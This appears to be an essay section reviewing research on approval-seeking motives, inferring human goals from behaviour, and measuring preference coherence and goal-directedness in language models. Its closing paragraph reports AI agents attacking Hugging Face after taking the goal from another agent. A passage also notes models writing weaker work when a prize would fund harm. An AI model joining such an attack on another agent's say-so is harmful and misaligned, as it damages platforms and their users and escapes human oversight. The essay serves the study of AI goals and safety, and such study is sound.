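A reader of Byrnes proposed that concern for approval might be a sensible rule for an uncertain world. The reader tips waiters in restaurants he will never visit again, because being considerate usually benefits him in ways he can't predict. Byrnes replied that a clever agent would drop such a rule whenever it clearly didn't help, just as he himself sometimes goes out in the snow without boots. Byrnes thinks the concern is inborn because it appears early in life and people can't stop caring even when nothing else depends on it. But babies depend on adults for everything, so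 they could instead learn very early that approval matters.

Another reader reported an experiment in which they replaced the person whose approval they usually imagined with a fictional character they chose. They began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before. One person's report is poor evidence, but researchers could run a similar experiment by asking people to imagine different audiences before making a private choice. If Byrnes is right, the choices should change with the audience. There is less reason to expect this if people act only from habit, although an imagined audience might also remind them of different habits.

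### People who care little about approval

Schmied imagines an animal as clever as a human but with less built-in social reward. He thinks it would become very good at dealing with its immediate surroundings but would never learn to plan in general.

The closest human cases may be sociopaths, who Byrnes thinks feel little or no Approval Reward. He describes a former boss, who became head of research at a major American university, as a high-functioning sociopath. Someone who can build a career like that without caring about approval must be able to plan in some other way. But Byrnes doesn't report a diagnosis, and the boss could have copied other people's career habits because they worked.

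One commenter pointed out that sociopaths also have a reputation for being lazy and impulsive, which fits Schmied's account better. Byrnes attributes this to low physiological arousal, which makes them bored and eager for thrills. Commenters disagreed about how many sociopaths end up in prison, and successful ones have good reason to hide their traits. A fairer test would take equally impulsive people and compare how well those with strong and weak social motives plan.

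Another reader complained that Byrnes had ignored autistic people, who may pay little attention to social approval but, according to the reader, commit fewer crimes. Byrnes replied that many autistic people seem to have unusually strong social reactions. Many strongly dislike eye contact, he argued, whereas someone with no social reactions would find looking at another person's eyes no more unpleasant than looking at a plant. If he is right, we can't use autism to learn what people are like without social motives.

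### Does approval explain too much?

Approval Reward can seem to fit any behaviour, because a person can always imagine somebody admiring it. One reader therefore found the idea too vague, and couldn't see what it predicted that other theories didn't. Another reader said that people enjoy making progress for its own sake. He gave the example of his ageing parents, who had started to exercise partly to please him, but also because they had decided it was worthwhile.

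Byrnes agreed that approval is only one of dozens of inborn drives. A hungry person may drive an hour to get food even if she is embarrassed about it. This makes his theory more plausible, but it also means we need independent evidence of when approval is the motive. Letting people save in private wouldn't rule out approval, because they could still imagine their friends' reactions. A better experiment would compare a savings goal that a person's friends admire with an equally attractive one that they find silly. If people enjoy progress itself, they should keep to both plans about equally well.

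Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival explanation of why people follow norms, in which psychological mechanisms specific to norms lead people to pick up the rules around them, obey them and punish those who don't. One of Byrnes's readers asked how approval alone could have started the punishing, since nobody would have admired it before it was common. Byrnes suggested that people first got angry with those who made their lives worse. Others then learned to infer a person's values from such anger, so showing it could win approval. This is possible, but he offers no evidence for it.

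Schmied concedes that abstract frames like his are "usually not strictly falsifiable". His strongest claim, that people don't plan at all, is falsifiable, and the visa and restaurant examples are evidence against it. His modest claim, that people copy most of the plans they consider, is consistent with these examples but is much harder to test.

### What they conclude about AI

In a note added in 2026, Schmied says that language models pursue coherent goals in complicated coding tasks because they imitate human planning, and training then reinforces the patterns that work. He therefore thinks an AI is less likely to become goal-directed if neither its training data nor its rewards encourage it. He is also somewhat less worried that an AI will secretly acquire unintended goals, because its developers can train its reasoning directly. But he doesn't think any of this rules out a dangerous AI.

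Byrnes is more worried. Language models imitate people, so they behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Researchers disagree about whether this will last as the models become more powerful, and Byrnes takes no side. An AI that learns mainly from rewards would have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers built it in, and he says nobody yet knows how. He also thinks Approval Reward cannot fit into the usual models of utility maximisers.

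In his 2026 notes, Byrnes considers giving an AI Approval Reward and a similar reward for other people's happiness, but leaving out the human enjoyment of seeing enemies suffer. With only the reward for happiness, the AI might strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin. Approval Reward could make it care about what people want for themselves, but Byrnes worries that this would fail once the AI was much more powerful than the people whose approval it wanted.

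## Inferring human goals, and measuring coherence in AI models

AI researchers have used the idea of utility maximisation in two ways. Some have built systems that infer what people want from their behaviour, though it is hard to tell people's goals from their mistakes. Others have argued that capable AI agents will act like utility maximisers, whatever their designers intended. Researchers have recently begun to test this second claim on language models, and have found them consistent in some ways but not in others.

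### A doughnut on the way to the café

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer someone's reward function, or how much she values each thing she might do, from her behaviour. Early methods mostly assumed that people do what is best for them, apart from random mistakes.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how this assumption can mislead. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose she values a doughnut at 10 and a café meal at 18, and discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by one plus the number of steps to get there. The shop is six steps away and the café is two steps further. At the start, the doughnut is worth 10/7 ≈ 1.4 and the meal 18/9 = 2, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the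 meal only 18/3 = 6, so she goes in.

An observer who assumes that Alice is consistent will struggle to explain her route. She could have bought a doughnut at a branch closer to where she started, and she would have kept walking if she had wanted the café. Beth has the same tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that calculates how likely each of many possible walkers was to take the observed steps. The walkers differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their lapses and how often they slip at random. They gave the program three walks by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and once took Beth's long route to the café. A version that assumed consistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as a slip. The full version put the probability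 that she preferred the café at 59%, since someone who simply liked doughnuts would have had little reason to walk around the shop.

Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought she preferred the café, which is close to an even split. People were more willing to blame temptation when they had already seen the walker choose the café twice. Without that background, they more often suggested that Alice liked the second branch better or hadn't known about the nearer one. A single walk can't rule out either of these reasonable guesses.

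### Why simplicity does not separate goals from errors

More observation would not be enough on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases. They point out that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Alice's walk fits all of these descriptions:

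- She wants to eat at the café but gives in to temptation.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, step by step, and is perfectly rational.
- She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option by her own standards.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, and it then needs only a few more lines to say that she loves what she does, hates it or doesn't care. So the last three descriptions are about as simple as any explanation can be. The first has to specify her biases and how strong each one is, so it is probably longer.

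We also can't use simplicity to distinguish the sensible description from its reverse, in which Alice wants the opposite and her planner makes the opposite mistakes. Putting a minus sign in front of both her goals and her planner hardly lengthens the program. A helper that picked the reversed description would work against everything she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the silly descriptions and the mirror image for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They don't prove that the sensible description is longer, but argue that it is because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. For example, people shown Allais's choices disagreed about which were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

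Asking Alice what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and we have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. We make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. A machine would need similar assumptions. Evans and colleagues supplied some by considering only walkers who try to get what they want and fail in a few specified ways.

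### When the observer knows how someone discounts

Even if an observer knows exactly how someone discounts, he may not learn enough to help her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved this for a large class of situations. The following example is simpler than their proof but shows the difficulty. Suppose a woman gives anything in the next period half its full value, and we see her exercise. Two quite different reward functions would make exercise equally attractive to her:

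| | Now | Next period | Value to her today | Value without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise is hard work but healthy | −4 | +10 | 1 | +6 |
| Exercise is fun but injures her | +6 | −10 | 1 | −4 |

She will exercise equally often in both cases, even if she sometimes makes mistakes and makes fewer when more is at stake. But an assistant that gives her future its full weight should encourage her in the first case and discourage her in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a few trivial exceptions, unlimited data from one environment leaves this kind of ambiguity whenever the assistant discounts the next period differently from the person it observes. The assistant could learn more by watching her in other environments, such as one where she can choose the later effect on its own.

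Skalse and Abate leave to further work the case where the observer is wrong about how someone discounts future rewards. The program that mistook behaviour like Alice's for a love of doughnuts made this error.

### Learning from ratings instead of behaviour

By 2026, nobody had found a way to infer goals without assumptions, as Levine's point about goals and beliefs illustrates. If we already know an agent's goal, though, its behaviour can reveal a good deal about its beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep performing well when an experimenter changes their environment. Suppose such an agent wants to cure patients, some of whom have a hidden condition. Treatment A helps only patients who have the condition, and treatment B helps only those who don't. If the agent switches from B to A when the share of patients with the condition reaches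 40%, it must expect A to cure patients with the condition 1.5 times as often as B cures those without it. Richens and Everitt show how to recover a whole causal model from many such switching points. But with people, we are usually trying to find out the goal.

Chatbot developers rely less on watching what people do. They train a model on people's judgements of its answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This also requires assuming that the judgements reflect stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and finds that the wording affected how harmful people rated the request. For example, one version of a question about a nuclear reactor mentioned "ignoring alarms", and the other "suppressing shutdown mechanisms". The raters may have made up their judgements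 on the spot. Or they may have thought that someone who uses the second phrase is more likely to be planning sabotage, which would be a sensible reason to rate it differently.

### Why expect AI agents to be maximisers?

Levine argues that competition should weed out agents that others can exploit, which is one reason to expect AI agents to resemble utility maximisers. Another is that developers train them by scoring their actions with a numerical reward, which builds in an objective from the start. He adds that a trained agent often doesn't adopt this reward as its own goal, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

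The question matters for safety because an AI that pursues one unintended goal over a long period could do far more damage than one that makes scattered mistakes. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call coherent, goal-directed behaviour a prerequisite for the more catastrophic risks.

Humans are the most capable species we know of, and people with the same failings as the Berkeley students who put off their Greek-letter task have built nuclear reactors and run large companies. If people can do this without a stable ranking of outcomes, capability alone doesn't require one.

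*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that takes this objection further. One group of people ranked various animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how coherent their behaviour was. The second group gave lower coherence rankings to those that the first group ranked as more intelligent. But these rankings are only impressions, and a company may look less coherent than an insect because it does far more things and outsiders may not know what it is trying to do.

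Humans may also be a poor guide to AI models, because nobody trained humans on an explicit objective. Consistency may help even people financially, since the Dutch households that made more consistent choices were richer. But an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid exploitation, as Thornley and Petersen argued against Wentworth's committee, so competition need not produce a single utility function. These arguments don't settle how coherent AI models will be, so it seems better to measure their coherence.

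### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested more than 20 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times, and swapped the order of the options because models often favour one letter.

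They then fitted a noisy utility function, in which an outcome's utility varies around an average from one answer to the next. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the first 84% of the time.

These functions predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. When the largest models could reply freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, they gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

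One result fits the picture of a maximiser less well. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and more capable models were generally more hyperbolic. Mazeika and colleagues read this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the distant future. But an agent that acted on such a curve would drop its plans as their dates approached, so more capable models look less consistent on this measure. The models may have learned the pattern from human writing. The experiment didn't test whether they would reverse a choice.

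### What happens when a model may decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions that gave it no way to express indifference, and calculated from its answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o with the same list of countries and two rating scales. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o valued all lives equally. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others.

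Many other models avoid choosing when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences. These made up between 48.2% and 100% of answers, depending on the model. Forced choices hide such gaps in preferences, in people as well as in models.

The forced answers still contain some information. If a model had no leanings, its answers to some questions would not predict its answers to others. A model may also call two options equal because it was trained to, even if it leans towards one of them.

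Superficial changes in wording seem to matter less than the range of permitted answers. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and inserted the questions into long programming tasks. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed.

When models had no clear preference, they often chose the same letter regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a tie, which makes their utility functions fit better. But it could also be a gap in the models' preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues didn't use Thornley's test of slightly improving one option to tell the two apart.

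### Improving an option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested newer models for outright contradictions by improving one of the options in a choice. If a model prefers a cure for a mild illness to a new concert hall, it should also prefer a cure for a serious illness to the concert hall. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three better and three worse versions of each. They then compared all seven versions with each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair.

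A series of seven passed if no better version ever won less often than a worse one against the same alternative. These are the shares that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models of every size did better when they could reason before answering. The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, so coherence did not consistently increase with scale, whereas it had in Mazeika and colleagues' tests.

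It is hard to say how bad these scores are. The test is strict in that one small dip anywhere in the series counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model passes if it always picks the alternative, however good the other option gets. The "correct" order also came from an AI model, though people revised some of the lists, so the models that failed may have had different but consistent views about which version was better. Ajavi and colleagues made this less likely by removing lists on which a second model, GPT-5.5, disagreed with the intended order.

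Together, the two studies suggest that a ranking can fit choices among a fixed list of outcomes well but still poorly predict choices among slightly different ones. The same was true of rankings inferred from the choices of people who picked the middle of the screen in budget experiments.

### Do the preferences motivate anything?

A model's ranking of outcomes might also have no influence on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first measured each model's ranking in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

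The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the work won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which was sometimes high and sometimes low in that model's ranking. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prize.

The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%. The models could have written better entries, since those written with a plea for effort in the prompt won 76.8% of the time. The prize also had some effect on their work. When it would pay for something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no prize.

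So these models' rankings predict their answers to questions about preferences but apparently not how hard they work. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although that would not explain the effect of the harmful prizes. Zhou and Ackerman didn't run the experiment on people, who might also write much the same essay for their favourite charity as for their tenth favourite. These models got nothing they chose, whereas a shopper's utility function comes from choices that determine what she takes home.

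### Systematic and scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues approached coherence through mistakes. If a model has a wrong goal and pursues it competently, its errors should all lean the same way. They divide a model's average error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, and all of it is bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its answers average 10, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

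They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually giving each model at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about how an AI should behave. For the tasks with right answers, they used versions of the formula suited to multiple-choice questions and software tests.

Errors were less systematic on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were again more incoherent, though about equally accurate. A model might reason for longer because its reasoning has already become confused, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model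 except Sonnet 4. This fits Ajavi and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes choices more coherent.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were at least as scattered, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, as if the models learned what to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

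Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will often look like industrial accidents, and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This may be too reassuring, because their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If a model's bias² falls from 6 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, although the model has become more reliable. Variance is also easier to remove than bias. When they averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. They point out, however, that an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

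The tests also provide little evidence about goals, because a model can fail an exam question in a different way each time and still have the same goal throughout. The tested models date from 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at long tasks. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best systems succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about 16 hours, which is hard to do without keeping to one goal over many steps.

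That purpose doesn't have to be the agent's own. Levine also describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after another AI agent had supplied the goal. Their behaviour was too organised to be scattered error. But it doesn't show that each agent had a stable ranking of outcomes, since they had picked up the goal from one another.
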